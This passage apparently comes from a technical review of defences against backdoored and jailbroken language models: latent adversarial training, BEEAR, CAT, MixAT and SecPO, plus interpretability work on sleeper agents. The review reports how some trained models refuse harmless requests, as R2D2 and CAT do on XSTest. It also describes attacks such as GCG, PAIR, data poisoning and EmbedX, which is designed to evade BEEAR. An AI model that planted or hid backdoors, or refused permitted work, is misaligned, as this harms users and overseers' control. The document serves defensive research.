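DPO alone used the same pairs of answers, so the large difference between the second and third columns of scores comes from the attack. Narrowing can't explain the difference, because these tests used the exact trigger. DPO alone made the CalatheaOrnata backdoor slightly worse, as training without the trigger sometimes did in Casper and colleagues' experiments.

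The approximate triggers were strings that Cod, the third-place team in the competition, had found by searching for text that made harmful answers more likely. Adding these strings to the prompts helped DPO with two of the backdoors, but changed the scores for the other three by about 0.3 or less. Even for SpyL4bb, where the strings helped DPO reach a positive score, LAT without them scored much higher. The approximate triggers therefore helped far less than the hidden-layer attack. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test fragments of the triggers, so it is unclear whether DPO with these strings left the backdoors unchanged or narrowed the set of strings that trigger them.

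The triggers still lowered scores after LAT. After DPO with LAT, the five models scored 3.9 on average without a trigger and 1.9 with one. The gap was widest for ILoveAppleJuice, where the score fell from 3.947 without the trigger to 0.001 with it. An odd string at the end of a prompt might also lower the score of a model that has no backdoor, but the test included no such model for comparison.

LAT usually lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. The exception was the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model trained with approximate triggers, which scored 44.1% with LAT and 46.4% without it.

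Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test it on a sleeper agent. All five of their backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests when a keyword appears. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code may be harder to target, because the good and bad answers look much more alike. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT can be hard to tune, and that the dataset, the layers and the size of the attack all affect the result. They say their results support but do not confirm their hypothesis that LAT removes the parts of the model responsible for bad behaviour.

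### One shift for every prompt

In targeted LAT, the attacker can produce the bad answer in a different way for each prompt, but a trigger must work on many requests with the same few tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that an attack shared by all prompts might therefore be better at targeting the main mechanism behind a behaviour. BEEAR uses a shared attack of this kind.

Zeng and colleagues based this design on the activations of six backdoored models. They plotted each model's layer 9 activations for prompts with and without the trigger. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In each model, adding the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction across prompts. The researchers concluded that a backdoor's effect is close to adding one fixed vector to the activations,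 whatever the trigger looks like.

The plots are not strong enough evidence for this conclusion. A two-dimensional plot can hide many smaller differences between prompts. There was also no comparison with a model without a backdoor, and adding the same string to every prompt would presumably shift that model's activations too.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* provides firmer evidence on a related question, whether different backdoors change a model's hidden layers in similar ways. The researchers planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors in the same model and averaged the change that each trigger caused at the last token. They compared the two averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and between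 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types. It varied more in earlier layers. The researchers note that the similarity may partly reflect the model's answers, since all the backdoors made it do the same thing.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. With $h$ now standing for the first nine layers again, and $g$ for the rest, the first step looks for a single shift that works on all $N$ harmful requests:

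$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(h(E(x_i))+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g(h(E(x_i))+\delta),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

The first loss pulls the model towards the bad answer, and the second pushes it away from the safe one. All the prompts share one shift, which starts at zero and covers only the last five positions of each prompt, so the attacker has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers to adjust. The published algorithm doesn't limit the size of the shift.

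The second step freezes the shift and trains the model to give safe answers despite it, along with normal answers to $M$ ordinary prompts $u_j$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(g(h(E(x_i))+\delta^{*}),\, y_i\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(u_j),\, v_j\big).$$

Here $v_j$ is the desired answer to $u_j$. In the next round, developers search for a new shift in the updated model. They don't have the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate and instead stop when the model's MT-Bench score levels off.

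For the seven jailbreak backdoors, the safe answers were the model's own answers to 400 harmful requests without a trigger, and the bad answer was the single token "Sure". This target is much vaguer than the planted behaviour, and many of the planted harmful answers may not begin with "Sure". For the sleeper agent, the developers had more information about the planted behaviour. Their 1,000 bad answers came from the dataset of vulnerable code used to plant the backdoor, although from a part that the backdoored model had not seen.

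### Eight models and seventeen coding tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. They tested the first seven on 120 new harmful requests with the true trigger in place, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Backdoor | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 12-token trigger at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| "SUDO" at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
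| 12-token trigger at the front | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| "SUDO" at the front | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| First RLHF backdoor | 99.16% | 0.83% |
| Second RLHF backdoor | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Sleeper agent, vulnerable code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

All eight ended below 10%, whether the trigger was at the front, at the end or both. The token search that the team used for comparison failed when it searched the wrong position. BEEAR did not need the trigger's location, because attention can carry the trigger's effect to the last few positions by layer 9.

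The sleeper-agent result rests on only 17 tests. Zeng and colleagues planted the backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, asked it to complete 17 pieces of code, and checked each answer with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws. The drop from eight unsafe answers to none is too large to be chance. But a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 17 tasks. The tasks also overlap, with three each on SQL injection, passwords written into the code and unsafe loading of data. The result therefore shows that BEEAR weakened the backdoor, but the tasks are too few and too similar to establish that the model now writes unsafe code less than 10% of the time.

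One of the two RLHF backdoors was CalatheaOrnata, which Sheshadri and colleagues also tested. After BEEAR, the model's reward was 2.79 without the trigger and 2.71 with it, so the trigger made almost no difference. After DPO with LAT, the reward was 3.08 without the trigger and 1.56 with it. The two teams may have used different test prompts, so the gaps are more informative than the scores. On this backdoor, BEEAR's single shared shift at one layer seems to have worked better than LAT's separate attacks at four layers.

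The models' MT-Bench scores rose after BEEAR in all eight cases, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that planting the backdoors had damaged some of the models. One scored 3.62 before the repair, while the original Llama-2 model scores 6.37, so some of the gain was probably recovery from this damage. Zeng and colleagues also note that MT-Bench mostly measures style and could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

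BEEAR depends on developers guessing what kind of behaviour the backdoor causes. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may fail if the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the developers train against harmful requests in general. A shared shift towards "Sure" might also have little to do with the backdoor. Other researchers have found single directions in a model's activations that control refusal, even in models without backdoors. BEEAR may find such a direction and teach the model to keep refusing when something pushes its activations that way. This would still stop a trigger that turns off refusals in the same way, but not a backdoor unrelated to refusal.

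### Later tests of BEEAR

Other teams have had mixed results with BEEAR. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tested it as a baseline against three backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
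| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| A sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

BEEAR's best result left the model much less useful, with its MT-Bench score falling from 5.30 to 1.59. The model stayed useful with the other two triggers, but the style backdoor still worked more than half the time. A style is spread over the whole prompt, so it may not produce as consistent a shift as a fixed string.

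The dummy-backdoor method, which plants a second backdoor and then removes it, did best on all three, although it trains only on text. Training on text alone can therefore also work against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. But a wrong guess about the behaviour can make this method fail too, since a dummy backdoor that added an insult to answers did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. The team was also comparing its own method with others, and may not have found the best settings for BEEAR.

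How an attacker poisons the training data can matter even more than the trigger. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different team from BEEAR's, tested BEEAR on two kinds of poisoning. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the target label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so each example still looks correct. The team poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both ways, using two classification datasets and one of harmful requests.

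BEEAR cut the average success of the dirty-label backdoors from nearly 98% to 17.3%. The clean-label backdoors still worked about 90% of the time, down from about 95%. A defence called RepGuard showed the opposite pattern, with 30.6% of clean-label attacks and 91.7% of dirty-label attacks still succeeding. Zeng, Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two kinds of backdoor use the model's internal features.

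*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEEAR on smaller models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The attack, BackdoorUnalign, used Shakespearean quotations as triggers for harmful answers. BEEAR reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 0% in Qwen3-4B, but only from 88% to 55% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and it barely changed the rate in a 1-billion-parameter one. In the instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose after BEEAR, from 2% to 4% on one set of requests and by 20.2 percentage points on another.

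The paper suggests that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe answers. Some of these tests also left little for BEEAR to remove, including one where the backdoor worked only 2% of the time. In the same paper's experiments with other defences, the smallest Llama model complied with at least 96% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

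Attackers can also design backdoors to resist BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues suggested that triggers might evade it if they moved the activations along more varied paths. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack called EmbedX that makes the shift in activations harder to find. The attacker optimises a vector as a soft trigger, trains the model to respond to it, and then changes the input embeddings of tokens such as "mn" and "cf" to match that vector. According to EmbedX's developers, BEEAR reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 44.5%. When they added constraints on how the trigger changes the model's activations and gradients, BEEAR reduced the success rate only to 82%.

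None of these later comparisons includes targeted LAT. Its results on backdoors still rest on five keywords from one competition.

### What differs besides depth

The closest comparison is between CROW, which attacks the input embeddings, and BEEAR, which attacks hidden layers. BEEAR did far better than CROW in the *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests. But in the comparison by Zeng, Niu and colleagues, they were almost equal on dirty-label attacks, 15.6% of which still succeeded after CROW and 17.3% after BEEAR. Both failed on clean-label attacks. Even if BEEAR consistently did better, that would be weak evidence that attacking hidden layers helps, because BEEAR also uses information from developers about what the bad behaviour looks like, and CROW does not.

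The other methods differ in several ways at once:

| Method | Where it attacks | What it aims for | One attack for all prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues' embedding attack | Input embeddings | Away from the good answer | No |
| CROW | Input embeddings | Abrupt changes between layers | No |
| SANDE | Added input vectors | The planted response | Yes |
| Targeted LAT | Four hidden layers | A harmful answer | No |
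| BEEAR | One hidden layer | "Sure", or vulnerable code | Yes |

Targeting could explain much of the difference between the untargeted embedding attacks and the two hidden-layer methods. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted with untargeted attacks only on jailbreaks, so we don't know how much targeting contributed to their backdoor results.

Sharing one attack across all the prompts may also matter, because it rules out perturbations that work on only one request. But Targeted LAT succeeds without sharing, so sharing can't be essential. The number of layers attacked also differs. An attacker who can perturb four layers, each within its own radius, can do more than an attacker who can perturb only one, even if none of the four is a better place to attack than the input. BEEAR's success with one layer suggests that four are not necessary, but its perturbation isn't limited by a radius.

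SANDE is the embedding method most like BEEAR, since it is targeted and fits one set of vectors to many prompts. Its main results were as good as BEEAR's best, though its developers knew at least the first token of the planted response. Zeng and colleagues did not test SANDE but argued that it relies on knowing the trigger's position. Tests of different positions by SANDE's developers suggest that it does not. So there is no clear evidence that hidden-layer attacks remove backdoors more reliably than embedding attacks that are targeted and share their vectors across prompts.

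Only Casper and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same backdoored language models, and their results were mixed. A fairer test of whether depth matters would move the attack in BEEAR or targeted LAT to the input embeddings, retune its size and change nothing else. Sheshadri and colleagues had most of what this test requires, since they already trained against embedding attacks in their jailbreak experiments. Zeng and colleagues came closer, running BEEAR separately at every layer from 1 to 31 but not at the input embeddings.

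## Does resistance to embedding attacks carry over to real prompts?

Nobody seems to have tried CAT or CAPO, the targeted embedding methods, on a backdoored model. Most of the evidence on whether training against artificial vectors protects a model from real text comes from research on jailbreaks. As with triggers, developers don't know in advance what a jailbreak will look like.

### CAT and CAPO against three text attacks

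Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their trained models with three methods that produce real text: the token search GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm; and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. They used 40 harmful requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how many of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story about a lost puppy", the model answered.

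| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
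| Llama-2-7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO, but the text treats it as CAT.)

GCG became much less successful against every model, even though the attacks in training only shifted existing embeddings and never added a token. The embedding attacks were essential to this improvement. When the researchers ran CAPO without them, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points against Gemma and rose by 2.5 points against Phi-3-mini.

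Protection against PAIR was much less consistent. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate against Phi-3-mini and lowered it only from 90% to 77.5% against Mistral. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-mini, but a fourth attack, which puts 64 examples of compliance before the request, still worked 17.5% of the time. That attack never worked against any of the CAT models.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks could therefore test robustness to text attacks using little compute. But their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. Embedding attacks of unlimited size still broke every trained model, as Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem predicts.

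### Needless refusals

R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, stopped GCG and AutoDAN completely. PAIR still worked on 60% of requests according to the table, or 40% according to the text. The R2D2 model also refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests.

The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own models when they rephrased the harmful requests politely. R2D2 complied with 12.5% of the rephrased requests, the CAT version of Mistral with 15%, and the CAT version of Zephyr with none. Learning the style of the training examples instead of what makes them harmful is similar to narrowing, because in both cases the model behaves well only on inputs that resemble the training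 data.

The 40 harmless requests probably make CAT look better than it is. Of 5,700 general-knowledge questions asked in chat format, R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch needless refusals. The original Zephyr model answered 98.8% of them, the CAT version 50.8% and the R2D2 version 33.6%. Some of CAT's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind.

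### Adding hidden-layer attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether hidden-layer attacks improve on embedding attacks. They started with refusal training, which teaches Llama-2-7B-Chat to prefer refusals to harmful answers. They then added R2D2, embedding attacks alone, or embedding attacks with targeted attacks on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

They used different text attacks. A prefilling attack writes the start of the model's answer, AutoPrompt is an older token search method, and the many-shot attack combines GCG with a long series of examples in which a chatbot complies.

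| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

R2D2 did slightly better against the two plain token searches, which resemble the attacks it was trained on, but training against embedding attacks did better against the rest. The embedding method took about 9 times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much.

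Adding hidden-layer attacks gave the best average robustness. But embedding attacks alone had already brought every success rate down to 4.3% or less, so adding hidden-layer attacks could lower each rate by at most 4.3 percentage points. Measurement error may be nearly as large. The standard error of the prefilling result was 2.1 points over three training runs. Sheshadri and colleagues also estimate that in some cases, most of the answers their automatic judge counted as successful attacks were harmless.

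They also trained Llama-3-8B with both embedding and hidden-layer attacks, which cut PAIR's success rate to 3.3%, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. But they did not train this model with embedding attacks alone, and they trained neither model with hidden-layer attacks alone, so their results show that the combination works but not which attack contributes more. In a separate test, training with untargeted hidden-layer attacks protected about as well as training with targeted ones against some jailbreaks, but much worse against others. Targeting may therefore matter for backdoors too.

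### Rewritten requests

Dékány and colleagues tested CAT against more kinds of text attack. They added PAP, which rephrases a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies; TAP, which searches a tree of possible rewrites; and a collection of jailbreaks written by people. They counted the requests on which at least one attack succeeded, with the unmodified request included as an attack. This measure is stricter than an average, and it reflects the fact that a real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work.

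| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | – |

In Llama-3-8B, training on embedding shifts and training on paraphrases protected against different attacks. CAT, which trains on embedding shifts, cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's success rate was 70%, slightly higher than the 67.5% without any defence. Training only on paraphrases cut PAIR's success rate to 22.5%, but GCG's rose to 52.5%.

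This is what the small radius would lead us to expect. A paraphrase uses different tokens and often more of them, so it lies far outside the region that CAT covers around the original request. MixAT moves this region by paraphrasing the request first and then attacking the paraphrase's embeddings. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$, its attacks come from the set

$$\{E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

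MixAT uses a paraphrase in half of the training batches and the original request in the other half. Dékány and colleagues also tried alternating between unshifted paraphrases and shifted versions of the original request. With this variant, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT. Shifting the paraphrases, as MixAT does, therefore adds some protection.

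The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When the researchers prepared all the attacks in advance using the original model, the share of vulnerable requests in Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. MixAT's effect on needless refusals varied by model. After MixAT, Zephyr answered 74% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 50% for the team's own CAT-trained version, but Llama answered only 40%, compared with 48.4% after CAT.

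Some of these results conflict with earlier ones from Xhonneux and colleagues. Against the R2D2 model, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests in *MixAT* but 60% in the earlier paper. Against the released CAT version of Zephyr, the figures were 42.5% and 10%. Both papers used 40 requests from HarmBench, but *MixAT* left out those about copyrighted text. PAIR's success also depends on the model that rewrites the requests and on chance in its search. One PAIR test on 40 requests is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

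Hidden-layer attacks had no consistent advantage here either. A Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri's team released was vulnerable on 40% of requests, about half the rate for CAT. But Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the public code, and their own version was vulnerable on 67.5%. In Zephyr, one version of LAT left 97.5% of requests vulnerable. Another left 52.5% vulnerable, but it scored 22.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

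### More weight for the hardest examples

Instead of adding new attacks, developers can make training concentrate on the ones that still succeed. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes a method called WARDEN, which replaces the average loss with one that gives more weight to examples where the loss is high. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$, its weight is proportional to

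$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\lambda + \kappa}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\lambda$ usually changes during training. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3, and $\lambda + \kappa = 2$. The harder example then gets 73% of the weight instead of half. A smaller $\lambda$ would give it even more.

In Mistral-7B, the best version of WARDEN cut CAPO's average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%. Added to CAT, it cut GCG's success from 32.5% to 17.5%. But the researchers tested only direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not test PAIR, TAP or PAP, the attacks that CAT handled worst in *MixAT*.

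WARDEN gives hard examples more weight but leaves the embedding attack unchanged, so it can't train the model against failures that the attack doesn't find. The WARDEN paper acknowledges that this reweighting does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. If an embedding attack partly activated a backdoor on a few prompts, WARDEN would make training concentrate on those prompts, which might remove the backdoor or only narrow the range of prompts that activate it.

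### A test on prompt injection

Training with embedding attacks worked less well against prompt injection. *SecPO* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO to ignore instructions hidden in the material it read. The baseline used fixed text injections. Six other versions kept an injection in the text and added ten embedding vectors, which the attacker adjusted for five or ten steps to make the model obey the injection.

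| Place of the added vectors | Injection success, 5 steps | Injection success, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaps in the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Injections succeeded 98.1% of the time without a defence and 1.8% after training on fixed text. More attack steps always improved security but made the models less useful. With the vectors between sentences, increasing the steps from five to ten cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45.2% to 25.9%.

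This test favoured the baseline because it used fixed templates much like the baseline's training data. The baseline usually failed against attackers that adapted to it. Two search methods, each allowed up to 800 attempts per request, succeeded 84.6% and 89.1% of the time, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 95.1%. *SecPO* gives no results for the embedding-trained models against these attackers, so those models could be more or less secure than the baseline.

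Training on stronger text attacks helped against the adaptive attackers. During training, the researchers ran PAIR for up to 240 attempts per injection and kept the best one. With the same DPO loss as the baseline, this cut the success rates of the three adaptive attackers, none of which had appeared in training, to between 23.5% and 31.9%. A search over real text can therefore also teach a model to resist attacks it has not seen, if the search is strong enough.

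### A theory of why embedding attacks can help

Fu and Wang looked for a mathematical reason why shifting vectors in training should protect a model against changes to its actual input. They studied a much simpler model, with one layer of attention and no softmax, on in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ solved examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by a new input. The hidden weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict the answer for the new input.

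The model first multiplies each input $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W^E$. During training, the attacker can shift each embedding $W^E x_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. During testing, the attacker can instead shift only the last $M$ inputs, each by up to $\rho$, which represents a jailbreak suffix.

The exact training loss is hard to analyse, so Fu and Wang replaced it with a simpler expression that is never smaller. They solved for the model that minimises this expression, given certain starting weights, and proved that its squared error under the test attack is at most

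$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W^E$, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. The $\mathcal{O}$ notation hides constants. Because $\varepsilon$ is in the denominator, a larger training radius lowers this bound on the error under input attacks. The second term doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so the bound never falls to zero.

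The size of this effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. If all the singular values are 1, a radius of 1 halves the fraction, while a radius of 0.05 lowers it by less than a thousandth of a percent. If training doubles all the singular values, a radius of 1 lowers the fraction by only about 6%. Miyato and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping their embeddings at a standard scale.

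Fu and Wang conclude that the singular values should be neither too large, which raises the numerator, nor too small, which lowers the denominator. They therefore added a penalty to CAT for how much the singular values vary:

$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2,$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is their average and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument for applying the theory to real models is an analogy. A real model also computes embeddings by multiplying by a matrix, and CAT also shifts those embeddings. But a real model has many nonlinear layers, and producing a harmful answer is very different from making an error in a regression. Lowering the limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

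Fu and Wang tested the penalty on six chatbots, with mixed results. In Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in usefulness. In Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's rose from 36.7% to 65.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The penalty may not be responsible for these changes, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary CAT. A lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust, as happened in Vicuna.

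They kept the radius at 0.05 throughout, so their experiments don't test the theory's main prediction. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius in Gemma models trained with CAPO. They report that a larger radius made the models more robust but less useful, as the theory suggests, although their appendix describes the opposite effect.

### From jailbreaks to backdoors

All the jailbreaks in these experiments have to overcome the model's refusals. If much the same mechanism triggers refusal for every harmful request, strengthening it could protect the model against suffixes, paraphrases and other prompts at once. This would explain how training on tiny embedding shifts can stop a GCG suffix that lies far outside the radius used in training.

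A backdoor does not have to involve refusal. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour, and the trigger may use a mechanism that embedding attacks do not exploit. Some backdoors turn off refusals, such as those that make a model comply with harmful requests after "SUDO", and CAT might weaken these. There is much less reason to expect CAT to affect a backdoor that writes vulnerable code in answer to an ordinary programming request. Even against jailbreaks, which always involve refusal, CAT often failed when the requests were rewritten.

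The theory doesn't fill this gap either. In Fu and Wang's regression task, every prompt follows the same rule and the attacker only disturbs the examples. The model has no second behaviour that a particular input could switch on. Their result concerns how far a disturbance can push the model's answer, and removing a planted response is a different problem.

Jailbreak tests also depend on the attacker's ability to find a prompt. If GCG fails on all 40 requests, a prompt that works may still exist, and training may only have made it harder to find. Someone who planted a backdoor doesn't need to search because they already have the trigger, so low jailbreak rates could overstate the protection against backdoors. But training only has to stop that one trigger from working, since it stays the same, whereas a jailbreaker can look for new weaknesses after the training.

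Researchers could test the shared-refusal explanation by planting two backdoors in the same model, one that turns off refusals and one that inserts vulnerable code. They could run CAT with harmful answers as the target, then test both backdoors with their true triggers. If only the first backdoor disappeared, they could repeat the training on a fresh copy of the backdoored model with vulnerable code as the target. If that removed the second backdoor, CAT would have failed the first time because its target was the wrong behaviour. If the second backdoor survived again, it would be more likely that shifts within the radius don't reach it, or that training only narrowed it.

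## What has been found inside backdoored models?

Attack success rates measure only a backdoored model's outputs. Researchers have also studied the internals of these models by reading activations, copying activations from one prompt to another, and editing weights. These methods can test whether a backdoored model contains one part that detects the trigger and another that produces the response, and whether different backdoors share either part.

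### A signal before the answer

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to use a sleeper agent's activations to predict whether it was about to write vulnerable code. They used a linear probe, which scores a prompt by how far its activations point in a chosen direction. To find the direction, they took two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They recorded the middle-layer activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other.

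The texts mention neither years nor code, yet the probe almost perfectly separated prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that did not. It ranked a random triggering prompt above a random non-triggering one 99.3% of the time. The method found no separation in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. The choice of question mattered less than it seems, because the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The two groups of prompts lie so far apart in the middle layers that many directions can separate them.

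In early layers, the last-token activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts looked alike. They differed most clearly at about 45% of the model's depth, and the difference then gradually shrank. The difference appeared only for coding questions, the only ones that trigger the backdoor. It therefore tracks whether the model will write vulnerable code. To produce it, the model must combine the year in the prompt with the type of request.

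The probe reads only the last token, so the model may detect the year earlier, where it appears in the prompt. The post also doesn't test whether removing the signal would stop the vulnerable code, and the split in *LLM Forensics* suggests that a feature can identify triggered prompts without controlling the answer. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how the team planted the backdoor.

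### Tracing a trigger by copying activations

Activation patching tests causes directly. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* applies it to the French and German backdoors in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on a prompt with a fake Latin trigger, copied in one activation from a run with the real trigger, and measured

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, activation copied}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger}).$$

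Here $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large $\Delta$ means the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

The comparison prompt has to be close to the original. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the prompt with random noise usually made Gaperon-8B produce degenerate text, which made the early layers look more important than they were. The fake triggers avoid this problem because they have the same number of tokens as the real ones.

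The three models combined information about the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. The researchers then copied the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that mattered most for French included three in layers 27 and 30 of 32. The model therefore detects the trigger early and uses that information to set the language much later.

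Many of these late heads also help process ordinary French and German. The researchers listed the ten most important heads for each trigger and the ten most important for continuing ordinary text in the same language. Depending on the model and language, the two lists shared three to six heads, whereas two random lists would usually share none.

Disabling the shared heads made German continuations less likely, whether the trigger or ordinary German text had set the language. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French that it became a default. Removing these heads would therefore damage the model's ordinary German and might not stop the French backdoor.

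Bouger and colleagues mention two other studies that located backdoors at different depths. Lamparth and Reuel traced them to feed-forward blocks in early layers, while Baker and Babu-Saheer found signs of them in later layers of a Qwen model. These findings are compatible if the first study mostly found the parts that detect the trigger and the second mostly found the parts that produce the response. But Baker and Babu-Saheer compared a poisoned model with a clean one, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* objects that this comparison does not separate the trigger's mechanism from everything else that the poisoning changed.

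### Cutting a direction out of the weights

Kim and colleagues edit a model's weights to remove a backdoor whose trigger they already know. Their method, NEEDLE, first averages each layer's activations separately over the tokens of triggered answers and the tokens of ordinary answers. It then takes the difference between the two averages, makes a small adjustment, and scales the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction $b$.

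The attention and feed-forward blocks each write to the residual stream through an output matrix $W$. Replacing $W$ with $W - b\,b^{\top}W$ would stop a block from writing anything along $b$. But $b$ overlaps with directions that the model uses for refusal. When the researchers removed $b$ alone from a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions linked to refusal and takes $u$, the part of $b$ at right angles to all of them. The edited matrix is

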